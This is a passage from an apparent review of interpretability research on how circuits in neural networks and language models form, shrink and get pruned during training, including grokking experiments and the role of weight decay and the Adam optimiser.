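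These results show that the model changes how it chooses between the names. It first copies a name that has occurred, and later also suppresses the name that has occurred twice. This change is compatible with the stable algorithm that Tigges and colleagues reported, because they began testing only once heads of every type were present. An algorithm can change while an ability forms, then stay much the same while other heads replace the ones that carry it out.

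The reversal at the second mention also occurred in OLMo 1B, although the early benefit of disrupting that mention was only 0.04, compared with a later harm of 5.14. Two GPT-2 models showed a similar order of development, but Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that all these models share one circuit. They also do not know why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once something promotes the repeated name, or the training data may determine the order.

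### Less overlap between examples in OLMo 2

A circuit averaged over many prompts can hide differences between those prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured those differences at ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Eight checkpoints come from the main stage of training, and two come from separate final runs, called anneals, in which the learning rate decays while the model trains on about 51 billion tokens of selected text.

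For each of 500 examples of a task, Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to list the top-scoring 10% of the model's 272 attention heads and MLP blocks, about 27 components. Reuse is the average share of a list's components that appear in at least 95% of the lists for that task. It was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, or about 12 to 18 components. It fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, reuse was 19–26% on indirect-object identification and lower on the other tasks. After the anneals, it fell to 7% on indirect-object identification, or about two components.

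This shows that the model relied less on one fixed set of components for all examples of a task. It is not evidence for or against sparsification, because every list had the same length by design. It is also consistent with the shrinking agreement circuit, because Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by their average effect over many sentences, which favours neurons that matter consistently.

Li and Subramani also measured whether the shared components were necessary. Their version of necessity subtracts the damage done by removing a random set of the same size and make-up:

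necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the whole model

For indirect-object identification, a larger circuit was built from the top 30% of components on each example. Its necessity was 50–70% for nearly the whole run, from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, but only 9–13% after the short final anneals.

Several things could explain this drop besides a new algorithm. Li and Subramani rebuilt the circuit at each checkpoint from components shared by at least 95% of examples, so if fewer qualified after the anneals, the ablation removed less of the network. The random control may also have become more damaging, and they warn that this small model is sensitive to it. In their five other models, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.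 The early circuit in OLMo 2 may therefore have consisted largely of components that every task needs.

Accuracy also changed during training, and indirect-object identification was one of the two tasks on which it changed most. On addition and the multiple-choice tasks, accuracy stayed near chance for most of the main stage, so an ablation could barely lower it. It then rose sharply during the anneals, for example from 2% to 37% on addition. The OLMo 2 results are good evidence that the components shared across examples change, but weak evidence about whether circuits reorganise while performance stays constant.

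### Forming early and settling early

A circuit can form before performance improves and still be changing when the improvement comes. Tigges and colleagues found that attention heads that copy names appeared during or just before the rise in performance on indirect-object identification, and that models became able to complete year ranges immediately after induction heads formed.

The components in each circuit kept changing after that. Across all four tasks, the overlap between a checkpoint's circuit and the final one fluctuated but tended to rise throughout training. Some of the fluctuation may come from the search itself, since repeated searches of one checkpoint can return different circuits. The agreement study gives stronger evidence of change because its scores come from direct interventions on each head. When Pythia 1B was already 99% accurate, the head that would eventually score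 highest was not yet among the top five.

The claim that circuits stabilise before performance does is therefore wrong for the components of the agreement circuit. It might still be true of algorithms described in broad outline, but there is little evidence for this. Tigges and colleagues checked the algorithm only after the circuit had formed, and Dahiya and Blondin found that the balance between copying and suppression shifted as accuracy recovered, not before.

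## What the discarded parameters were doing

When a circuit shrinks or changes its components, some parameters stop contributing to a function that the network still performs. There are four main explanations of what these parameters did earlier. They may have stored memorised answers that a general rule later made unnecessary. They may have been spare copies of parts that survived. They may have been working parts of a larger early circuit, before fewer parts took over its job. Or they may have been a scaffold, which the network needed to learn the later circuit but not to run it.

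### What each account predicts

Suppose the correct answer needs a boost of at least 1 to score higher than the alternatives. If two attention heads each add 1.5, either one is enough and the other is a spare copy. If each adds 0.6, removing either one makes the network answer incorrectly, so both are working parts.

To compare the accounts, a researcher can sort an early circuit's components into those that later drop out and those that survive, then remove one group or the other:

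| Account | Remove the parts that later drop out | Remove the parts that survive | Remove the dropouts and resume training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | accuracy on new examples holds or improves | accuracy on new examples falls | the later circuit forms as before or sooner |
| Spare copies | little change | little change | little change |
| Working parts | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | the network has to relearn part of the function |
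| Scaffold | no fixed prediction | no fixed prediction | the later circuit forms late or never |

If the parts are spare copies, accuracy falls only when both groups are removed. The scaffold account is about learning, so ablating a fixed checkpoint can't settle it. It is also compatible with the other accounts, since a working part of an early circuit could help a later circuit form.

### Memorised answers and old rules

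Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, described grokking as a competition between a dense subnetwork that memorises and a sparse one that generalises. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on a parity task with three relevant bits out of 40. At each stage of training, they deleted neurons with the smallest input weights first and counted how many they had to keep to leave every prediction unchanged. This count fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped, and ended at six or eight in all five runs. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of the three bits its own neuron, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six.

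The neurons that survived were no larger than the others, on average, until shortly before the jump. Then they grew rapidly while the rest shrank. This supports the idea of competition, but it doesn't show that the dense subnetwork was masking a finished solution. Before the jump, the network's accuracy on new examples was at chance and the future survivors were largely inactive, so removing the other neurons would probably not have improved that accuracy.

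Modular addition fits the memorisation account better. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, restricted loss fell before ordinary test loss, so keeping only the general circuit's waves improved performance on new examples, as the account predicts. But the filter was applied to the network's outputs, so the result doesn't show which parameters held the memorised answers.

Even a dense early network may do more than memorise. Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers on modular addition and found that test accuracy before grokking was above chance. This accuracy matched the share of test pairs that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers, such as 4 + 5 when 5 + 4 was in the training set. Accuracy on division, where swapping changes the answer, stayed near zero. Removing the whole dense subnetwork from the addition model might therefore cause the model to lose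 some correct answers.

A model can also keep a rule after it stops being useful. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets were valid. Two rules fit the training data: counting the brackets and checking that they nested properly. On unusual sequences, some one-layer models trained without weight decay followed neither rule and accepted any sequence that began with an opening bracket. These models were at least 99% accurate on ordinary data, even though that shortcut gets half of the invalid training sequences wrong.

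Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut comes from a vestigial circuit that the model needed early in training and later learned to suppress on familiar inputs. Some models that ended up counting had passed through a similar phase. If they are right, removing the circuit late in training would not affect accuracy on familiar inputs, but removing it while the model still relied on the shortcut would harm performance. Their evidence comes from the models' answers to unusual sequences, not from removing the circuit.

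### Spare copies

The four heads in Xu's code-word model are partly spare, because removing them together does almost twice as much harm as the separate removals add up to. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, developed a more direct measure of whether one component can replace another. They remove head i and multiply the output of head j, in the same layer, by whatever factor brings the model's output closest to the original. Their measure, conditional functional substitutability, is the share of the damage that this repairs:

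S(i→j) = 1 − D(i removed, j rescaled) / D(i removed)

D measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. If removing a head moves them by 0.010 and rescaling another head reduces that shift to 0.004, S is 0.6. The measure is "conditional" because Chen and colleagues calculate it separately for each input.

In the tests on image classifiers, most substitutes repaired only part of the damage. Choosing the best head and factor for each image repaired 37% of it on average, and choosing the head without tuning the factor repaired only 12%. The best substitute also varied by image, and for a typical head, no single substitute was best for more than 31% of images. Similarity between two heads' weights or attention patterns barely predicted whether one could replace the other.

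Larger groups can still be dispensable. Chen and colleagues removed nine of the 12 heads in the last layer of a vision transformer, and with the best choice of heads, accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.5%. However, they could find that choice only by testing every combination.

The test artificially amplifies the second head, so a high S does not mean that a backup is already active. The measure could also miss a perfect backup. If other heads compensate immediately when a head is removed, D is close to zero, and Chen and colleagues exclude such cases because the ratio becomes unstable.

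They also followed one vision transformer through 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The similarity between the pattern of substitutions in layer 11 and the final pattern was 0.61 at epoch 25, 0.24 at epoch 50 and 0.79 at epoch 75. A head that could replace another at one checkpoint might therefore be unable to do so at the next. Low values in the first few epochs do not show that the heads were independent, since removing any of them hardly changed the output.

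These results show that trained networks contain many partial substitutes, but not that training discards a head because another can replace it. To show that, Chen and colleagues would need to test whether the heads with the best substitutes were the ones that later lost their role.

### Working parts of a larger circuit

The clearest evidence for working parts comes from networks that find shortest paths. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, trained graph neural networks, which keep a vector for each node of a graph and update it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The task was to carry out two steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeatedly updates each node's distance d from a starting point:

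d_new(v) = min over neighbours u of [d(u) + w(u,v)]

Here w(u,v) is the length of the link between u and v. If one neighbour is at distance 3 with a link of length 2, and another is at distance 1 with a link of length 6, the possible routes have lengths 5 and 7, and the node keeps 5.

The network had 18,240 connections between neurons, and a penalty on the total size of its weights favoured using few of them. The network worked well on new graphs after about 1,000 epochs. The smallest circuit that He and colleagues extracted at that point had 73 connections. It had 31 at epoch 2,000 and reached its final size of 10 by epoch 3,000. The final circuit alone worked slightly better than the full network, and removing it raised the test loss from 0.06 to about 21,900.

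He and colleagues also ran the 10 final connections alone at earlier checkpoints. These did not generalise until about epoch 3,000, some 2,000 epochs after the full network did. The 73-connection circuit that worked at epoch 1,000 therefore needed at least some of the connections that training later removed, so these were not all leftovers. Four other networks with different starting weights behaved the same way, each using different neurons.

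A second version of the task shows what some discarded connections did. In this version, a node was not its own neighbour, so the network had to compare the node's current distance b with the best distance a that its neighbours offered. It did so using the identity

min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0)

The minimum of a and b can be computed as a − max(0, a − b). If a is 7 and b is 5, this gives 7 − 2 = 5. If a is 4 and b is still 5, it gives 4 − 0 = 4. The network generalised early, and at epoch 10,000 its circuit had 20 connections. The final circuit of 17 connections did not work on its own until about epoch 18,000. The connections that disappeared in between ran through a neuron that had helped to compute the minimum.

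He and colleagues conclude that the discarded parts were necessary rather than vestigial. This is well supported for the parts as a group, but it is less clear that each connection did something different. The network outputs a distance, so its answer depends on the combined strength of the pathways. If five pathways carry the same signal and each contributes 1 to a distance of 5, removing four leaves an answer of 1, even though the fifth carries all the information. Rescaling the remaining connections, as Chen and colleagues do with attention heads, would show whether the connections in the early circuit did different things or only added strength to the same signal.

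### Scaffolds

A scaffold should help a network learn and then become largely unnecessary. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) tests this prediction in simulated spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Some networks included units modelled on von Economo neurons, a type of brain cell. These units made learning more reliable, but networks that learned successfully without them were just as accurate. When the researchers removed the units after training, 80% of the networks trained with them kept their full performance. The researchers built these units into the networks, so the result does not show that ordinary training creates scaffolds.

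Transient structures that do arise in training may have a different history. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied a two-layer transformer that saw two labelled images of handwritten characters and then had to label a third. The third image always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore copy the matching image's label, or remember the class's usual label and look for it in the prompt.

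Singh and colleagues distinguished the two strategies by swapping the labels in the prompt. At first the model gave the swapped label, so it was copying, but later it gave the one it had memorised. Its second-layer heads, which carry a label to the output, hardly changed during this switch, while its first-layer heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

The experiments suggest that learning to remember helped the model learn to copy, rather than the reverse. When the researchers randomised the labels so that only copying could work, the model struggled to learn. It learned quickly when they gave it second-layer and output weights from a model that had learned to remember. Copying might have shaped those weights earlier, so they repeated the test with weights from a model trained only on data where copying could not work. Weights from the middle of that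 run still helped, but earlier and later ones did not.

Remembering therefore helped copying to emerge and then replaced it, a mixture of cooperation and competition that Singh and colleagues call "strategy coopetition". Remembering also formed on data that made copying useless, so it did not require copying as a scaffold. A simple model reproduces this history, with vectors a, b, c and d, whose target values have stars:

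loss = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) × ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

Each product is an outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others. Copying uses a, b and c, and remembering uses d, b and c, so progress on b and c helps both. The last term penalises having a and d at the same time, and μ makes copying slightly worse in the long run. Because d has more entries, it takes longer to learn. In simulations, a nearly reached its target and then fell back to zero as d grew.

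The model predicts that copying will last if it is as effective as remembering. Singh and colleagues tested this by giving the network a prompt that contained the exact image it had to label, instead of another example of the same class, and copying persisted. In the original experiment, copying had faded because a better strategy competed with it for the first layer, not because it was no longer needed as a scaffold.

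### Induction heads as a possible scaffold

The induction head is the leading candidate for a scaffold in language models. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that it could be a step towards function-vector heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this indirectly by weakening the pressure to copy. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Pythia's data but ignored the model's errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of all tokens.

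The altered model's accuracy at repeating random tokens ended 66% lower than an ordinary model's. A control that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens still scored 93.5% at step 5,000, compared with 13.3% for the altered model, so the smaller amount of training signal did not cause the drop. Yet on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, the altered model did about as well as the ordinary one, with an average accuracy of 19.5% against 20.6%. When none of the examples in the prompt contained the correct answer, the altered model scored higher, at 22.1% against 15.1%.

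The two models acquired this ability at similar times when tested without the answer in the prompt, and function-vector heads formed in the altered model too. Models therefore do not need strong induction heads to develop the ability to learn tasks from examples. Weak induction heads might still be necessary, because the training method reduced the number and strength of induction heads without eliminating them. The main comparison also uses only one training run per method.

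"Scaffold" can also refer to something permanent. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) use the word for about 50 sparse-autoencoder features that persist through most of training in each of two Pythia models. In Pythia 410M, removing these features together raised the loss by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for similar features that had not persisted. These persistent features are more like a foundation, so they do little to explain what the discarded parameters did.

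### The missing experiment on language models

No study of a language model seems to have run the full comparison. Xu's test of the three early induction heads in Pythia 1B comes closest. The model relied on these heads when the circuit formed but not at the end of training. Xu removed the heads as a group, so the test does not show whether each was needed or whether they helped later heads form.

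It is similarly unclear whether the neurons that dropped out of the shrinking agreement circuit were working parts or spare copies. If they were working parts, each would have contributed a small share, which would explain why Yao and colleagues needed so many neurons at step 2,000. Spare copies could also explain it, since ablation has little effect until it includes most of the copies. Yao and colleagues tested the top-ranked neurons as a set and did not separately ablate the ones that later dropped out.

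Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, edited attention heads at several Pythia checkpoints to see how models distinguish the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Removing the heads they selected impaired this ability, especially in the smallest model. But they selected heads whose attention to the helpful word (such as "marinated") rose and fell with the model's performance over training, so their method is poorly suited to finding parts that the model discards while keeping the ability.

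A direct test could start from Pythia 1B at step 2,000, when it already makes verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers would remove the neurons that later leave the circuit, first individually and then together, and resume training. They would repeat this with the neurons that stay. Because any damage might delay the later circuit while the model recovers, they would also need a control in which removing other neurons causes the same initial loss of agreement. If the later circuit were delayed longer without the neurons that leave than in the control, that would be evidence that those neurons had served as a scaffold for it.

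## Weight decay as a cause of pruning

Weight decay is the simplest explanation for why training discards parameters that once contributed, since a weight keeps its size only while the gradient counteracts the decay. The explanation is strongest when two circuits can give the same answers. Once one of them fits the training examples, the remaining error is too small to produce much gradient to maintain the other, and the decay penalty is lowest when the circuit with smaller weights produces most of the output.

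Researchers have used this argument to support the claims that weight decay causes a network to generalise, that it speeds up generalisation, and that it compresses what the network has already learned. These claims need separate evidence. For example, decay could prune a network after it has learned a task, even if the network would have generalised without decay.

### The half-life of an unsupported weight

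Under AdamW with learning rate η and decay strength λ, a weight that receives no gradient halves after

n = ln 2 / (ηλ)

steps. Mehendale and Chopra trained their modular-addition transformers with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1.0, which gives a half-life of about 693 steps. Their standalone MLP had a decay of 0.01 and therefore a half-life of about 69,300 steps. After 10,000 steps, an unsupported weight has practically vanished from the transformer but has lost less than 10% of its size in the MLP.

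Language models usually train with a learning rate that falls over the run, so the total shrinkage depends on the sum of the learning rates:

w_end / w_start = exp(−λ Σ η_t)

A hypothetical run lasts 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve from 0.0003 to 0.00003. The learning rates add up to about 23.6, so an unsupported weight ends at 9% of its starting size. The first halving takes about 24,000 steps and the third about 42,000, because the decay weakens as the learning rate falls. With a decay of 0.01, the weight would keep 79% of its size.

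Shrinkage at this rate is too slow to explain the fastest changes in language circuits. In Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues found that the number of neurons needed for half of the agreement behaviour fell from 555 to 83 between steps 2,000 and 5,000. In the hypothetical run, an unsupported weight shrinks by about 9% over 3,000 steps. A neuron's contribution would fall by about a sixth, because it depends on both its input and output weights. Unless Pythia's decay was many times stronger, gradient updates must have caused most of that early sparsification.

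### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed the argument about competing circuits into a theory. A circuit is efficient in this theory if it produces large output scores with a small parameter norm, which is the length of its weights treated as a vector. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, a higher score for the right answer always lowers the loss. The gradient therefore keeps enlarging every circuit that answers the training examples correctly, while weight decay keeps shrinking it. When these effects balance, the more efficient circuit ends up stronger.

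Under this theory, grokking occurs when a general circuit is more efficient than a memorising one but the network learns it more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two lookup tables, one that generalised and one that did not. Test loss fell late when both conditions held, never fell when the general table was less efficient, and fell without delay when the network learned both tables equally fast.

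How far the weaker circuit shrinks depends on the number of layers it spans. Suppose the right answer needs a total score of 10, of which the general circuit supplies g and the memorising circuit supplies m, and the memorising circuit needs twice the norm that the general circuit needs to supply a score of 1. If each circuit has one layer, its output grows in proportion to its weights, and the total squared norm is g² + 4m², which is smallest when g is 8 and m is 2, so both circuits remain. If each has two layers, doubling every weight quadruples the output, and the total squared norm is g + 4m, which is smallest when g is 10 and m is 0, so decay removes the memorising circuit. Varma and colleagues proved that both outcomes can occur in their simulation.

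Which circuit is more efficient also depends on the amount of training data, because a memorising circuit needs larger weights for each new example it stores, whereas a general rule covers new examples without larger weights. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which these networks could only memorise, and others on so much data that almost all of their output came from the Fourier algorithm. The weight norm at a given output score rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed level in the others, although it varied considerably between seeds.

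### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues used the critical size to predict that a network that has already generalised should lose its general rule if it continues training on fewer examples than that. With so few examples, memorising them takes smaller weights than applying the rule. They call this loss ungrokking. To test the prediction, they trained networks on all the pairs, continued training on subsets of different sizes, and found a sharp boundary below which test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The subsets contained no new examples, so the usual cause of forgetting, new material displacing old, does not explain the result.

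The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. Varma and colleagues had also predicted this, because stronger decay penalises both circuits more without changing which one can fit the data with smaller weights. Ungrokking is good evidence for the theory, and it also shows that training can discard a perfectly working circuit if another can fit the current data with smaller weights.

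Near the critical size, both circuits might instead contribute to the final network's output, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes, from 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended with partial generalisation, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. This evidence is weaker because semi-grokking is consistent with the theory but does not follow from it, and because many other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

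The theory is harder to apply to language models. It assumes a clear gap between a fast, inefficient way of fitting all the data and a slow, efficient one, but a language model needs many circuits that each fit part of the data. Weight decay may also preserve a circuit. Varma and colleagues cite a study in which the in-context learning provided by induction heads faded without weight decay but lasted with it. They suggest that copying from the context is a general rule and therefore efficient.

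### Small weights are not always sparse weights

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which can be small either because few weights are active or because the total is spread across many weights. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the second case with a linear model that has three weights and a single training example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that add up to 3 fit the example. The weights (3, 0, 0) are sparse but have a sum of squares of 9, while (1, 1, 1) has a sum of squares of only 3. Decay leads the model to (1, 1, 1), which adds any three numbers correctly, so here it produces the general rule by spreading the total across all three weights. The paper argues more generally that, after memorisation, networks follow the path that reduces the weight norm fastest while keeping the training loss at zero.

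*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), however, finds that ordinary weight decay alone can leave a model with only a memorised solution on problems whose true solution is sparse. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the only training example requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The true weights have a sum of squares of 1, but (0.8, 0.4) also fits and has a sum of squares of 0.8, so decay favours the denser, wrong answer. A penalty on absolute values would favour the true weights, whose absolute values sum to 1 rather than 1.2.

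Adding a layer can turn ordinary weight decay into a penalty proportional to each weight's absolute value. If each weight w is the product of two parameters a and b, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2|w|. This is why the memorising circuit disappeared completely in the two-layer example above. Whether decay prunes a circuit or spreads it out depends on the architecture as well as the strength of the decay.

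Normalisation can weaken the effect further. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) compares ordinary weight decay with a penalty on the sum of each matrix's singular values. With ordinary decay, the effective rank of the query and key matrices stayed near 25 and test accuracy stayed below 50% for 3,000 steps. The singular-value penalty cut the rank from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps, and accuracy passed 95% by step 3,000. Mehendale and Chopra's limits on rank did not speed up generalisation, so the benefit may depend on normalisation or on using a gradual penalty instead of a fixed limit.

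### How decay sets the delay

The evidence that decay speeds up generalisation is strong, at least for networks trained on modular arithmetic. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026), raising the decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the time to generalise from 1,090 epochs to 83. Each epoch was nine or ten steps, so generalisation took about one and a half times as long as decay alone would take to halve a weight at the weaker setting, and a little over twice as long at the stronger one. With a decay below about 0.016, almost no networks generalised within the training budget. With a decay of 10, the attention heads all developed the same pattern and the networks failed.

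Generalisation also tends to occur at a particular weight norm, though that norm differs between setups. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks trained with a weight decay of 3 generalised at norms within 1% of each other, even though the time they took varied sevenfold across a tenfold range of learning rates. That norm was about 49, compared with 63 at a decay of 0.3. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports similar norms in five networks of equal width, but an average weight size about three times as large in a narrower one.

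These results fit the idea that decay clears away memorised answers. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, propose that it also drives the network to learn new features. Their theory tracks how strongly small changes in the parameters can move the network's outputs along a given pattern in the answers, such as one Fourier wave. Call this strength Λ. After the network has fitted the training data, decay still pulls its outputs slightly towards zero. In a two-layer network with squared loss, the share of a pattern that remains as error is

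share = 2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the decay adjusted for the scale of the loss. If λ is 0.01, a pattern with a strength of 0.98 keeps an error of 2%, while one with a strength of 0.02 keeps an error of 50%. Training accuracy can be perfect throughout, because a score can fall short of its target and still be the highest.

The remaining error keeps the gradient active, which can strengthen the features that the network lacks:

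dΛ/dt = 2λ [ay / (Λ + 2λ) − Λ]

Here y is the strength of the pattern in the correct answers, and a measures how much correcting the error strengthens the features. If the correct answers don't contain the pattern, y is zero and Λ decays. If they do, Λ moves towards a positive value at which growth and decay balance. Decay therefore prunes unsupported features and also creates the error that makes useful ones grow. Both processes run at a rate proportional to λ, so the delay in training steps should be roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). But if decay is too strong, the balance point is too low for the network to generalise.

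Pracher and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 23 with 7,560 MLPs and 1,890 transformers, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. In both architectures, the time to generalise followed the predicted proportion. This does not confirm the mechanism, because they note that models with fixed features can show the same delay. Their fitted curve for the boundary between memorising and generalising MLPs implies that Λ rises by only 0.03% before the network generalises, and it needs a correction factor of about 25 to match the observed times. The fit supports the relationship between delay, learning rate and weight decay, but it is weak evidence of how much the features grow.

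An intervention gives more direct evidence that early features matter. Pracher and colleagues trained 40 networks for their first 3,000 steps to match the feature structure of a trained teacher. These networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for otherwise identical networks. The intervention changed many patterns at once, so the teacher's features may have helped in ways the equation does not describe.

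### Generalisation without decay

Weight decay is not necessary for generalisation, though a moderate amount can make it more likely. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, trained with squared loss, reached 95% test accuracy after about 12,700 steps without decay and 13,400 with a decay of 0.1. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a 12,000-parameter model learned addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without decay, 90% with a decay of 0.1 and none with a decay of 1.0.

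Other experiments suggest that weight decay is almost indispensable for generalisation. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, reports that all 24 runs with decay generalised and none of the 24 without it did. An earlier paper in the same series, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), reports that one of the 24 runs without decay did generalise, but unusually late. Training for a fixed time can't show whether a network will never generalise or just needs longer.

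Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, make the strongest claim against the need for weight decay. They trained networks to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher that had already learned modular arithmetic with a different modulus. These students generalised without weight decay, even with only 20% of the possible examples, and their weight norms grew, so falling norms are not necessary either. But the teacher supplied information that ordinary labels do not contain. Networks trained on 30% of the examples with neither a teacher nor weight decay failed to generalise within 15,000 steps, so the students' results do not show that decay is unimportant in ordinary training.

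Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover generalisation without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, and that the speed of the transition depends on both this preference and weight decay. This would explain why grokking is usually slower without decay, but it also makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers can measure gradient descent's preference separately.

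Differences in loss function and learning rate explain some of the disagreement. Squared loss penalises scores above their target, whereas cross-entropy lets scores keep growing. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, trained with cross-entropy at the original learning rate, generalised within 100,000 steps in only one of five seeds. It generalised in every seed at three and ten times that rate.

Smaller weights may also help by making each update larger relative to the weights. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1%, but a weight of 0.5 by 2%. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) tested this by periodically rescaling networks to their original norm. The rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently, whereas networks whose norm could vary needed strong decay to do so. This suggests that decay sometimes helps by preventing growing weights from slowing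 learning, and that a small norm has no benefit in itself.

### Removing decay after generalisation

To find out what weight decay does late in training, Xu tracked the direction in which the attention weights had moved most over five consecutive updates, called the spectral edge, and measured how much of the movement along it came from the gradient and how much from decay. Before generalisation, the gradient accounted for 97.6% of the squared movement on the bracket-depth task (Dyck) and 88.7% on the command-translation task (SCAN). At generalisation, its share fell to 5.3% on Dyck and 0.2% on SCAN, and decay accounted for the rest.

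These figures describe only one direction of the update. The switch also did not last on Dyck, where the gradient's share was back at 87% late in training, compared with 2% on SCAN. Xu found that deleting the leading two directions from the attention weights badly damaged the Dyck network, although small movements along the leading one hardly affected its output. This is probably because decay pulls the weights straight towards zero, so a direction dominated by decay runs largely along the weights. Moving slightly along it rescales the weights a little, while deleting it removes much of what the network has learned.

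Xu then changed the decay in a Dyck network that had already generalised and continued training:

| Decay | Test accuracy | Depth readable by a linear formula (R²) | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 0.898 | 17.7 |
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 0.982 | 0.851 | 15.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.985 | 0.709 | 14.3 |

Without decay, the network kept nearly all of its accuracy while its weights grew and bracket depth became easier to read from its activations. A small nonlinear network could read the depth almost perfectly at every setting, so decay had changed how the information was stored without removing it. This is good evidence that decay continues to compress a network after it has generalised, in the sense of making its weights smaller and its encoding less direct. Xu did not measure whether the computation used fewer components, so the experiment does not show that decay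 prunes a circuit.

A much longer run might also have ended differently. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained an MLP on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to around 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. (They describe this as a collapse to chance, but chance on ten digits is 10%.) By the end, some weights had grown extremely large, and patterns in the first layer resembled particular digits. With a decay of 0.01, test accuracy stayed close to its peak. At their learning rate, that decay alone would halve a weight in about 139,000 steps, so the run was far longer than even weak decay needed to remove unsupported weights.

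This suggests that decay can help preserve a general rule even when the network did not need decay to learn it. The experiment used starting weights eight times their normal size, which may have made the network unusually prone to overfitting. However, a version with starting weights four times the normal size also collapsed. But decay does not guarantee stability. In Verma's longest runs, 4 of 20 networks lost their ability to generalise even though decay remained on throughout.

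### When stronger decay preserves rank

In Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, the network's effective rank fell less late in training when weight decay was stronger. It fell by 14.9% without decay, 9.7% with a decay of 0.01 and 0.5% with a decay of 0.1. If decay caused all late compression, the rank should have fallen further as decay increased.

The explanation is that effective rank depends on the relative sizes of the singular values, so it can fall because the largest ones grow, even if none of the others shrink. Mehendale and Chopra saw this kind of change in the MLP's first layer. At the default decay of 0.01, the largest singular value roughly doubled between steps 20,000 and 100,000, while the weakest 63 directions kept their size. Decay limited the growth of the leading directions and so kept the rank higher. (The size of the effect also depended on a setting of the Adam optimiser.)

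Other networks behave more as the decay account predicts. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that no low-rank solution seemed to develop without weight decay. Yet when those networks trained on 90% of the data without decay, generalisation still coincided with their lowest effective rank. So a fall in effective rank is not enough to show that decay caused pruning. Researchers also need to check whether the smaller singular values shrank, because effective rank can also fall when the larger ones grow.

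## The optimiser and gradient noise as causes of pruning

Weight decay removes a weight only when the gradient updates are too weak to counteract it, and the strength of those updates depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Two networks trained with the same loss function and decay strength but different optimisers can therefore end up using very different numbers of neurons. Gradient noise may also remove neurons, because the weights can drift by chance into arrangements that training cannot leave.

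### How Adam treats a weak gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m_new = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v_new = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w_new = w − η m_new / (√v_new + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below one, and ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages early in training.) If the gradient is steady, m equals g and √v equals the size of g, so the weight moves by about η per step whether the gradient is 0.01 or 0.00001. A weak gradient is a disadvantage only when it is opposed by some part of the update that does not scale with the gradient. *Grokking Can Be Steered* identifies three such parts.

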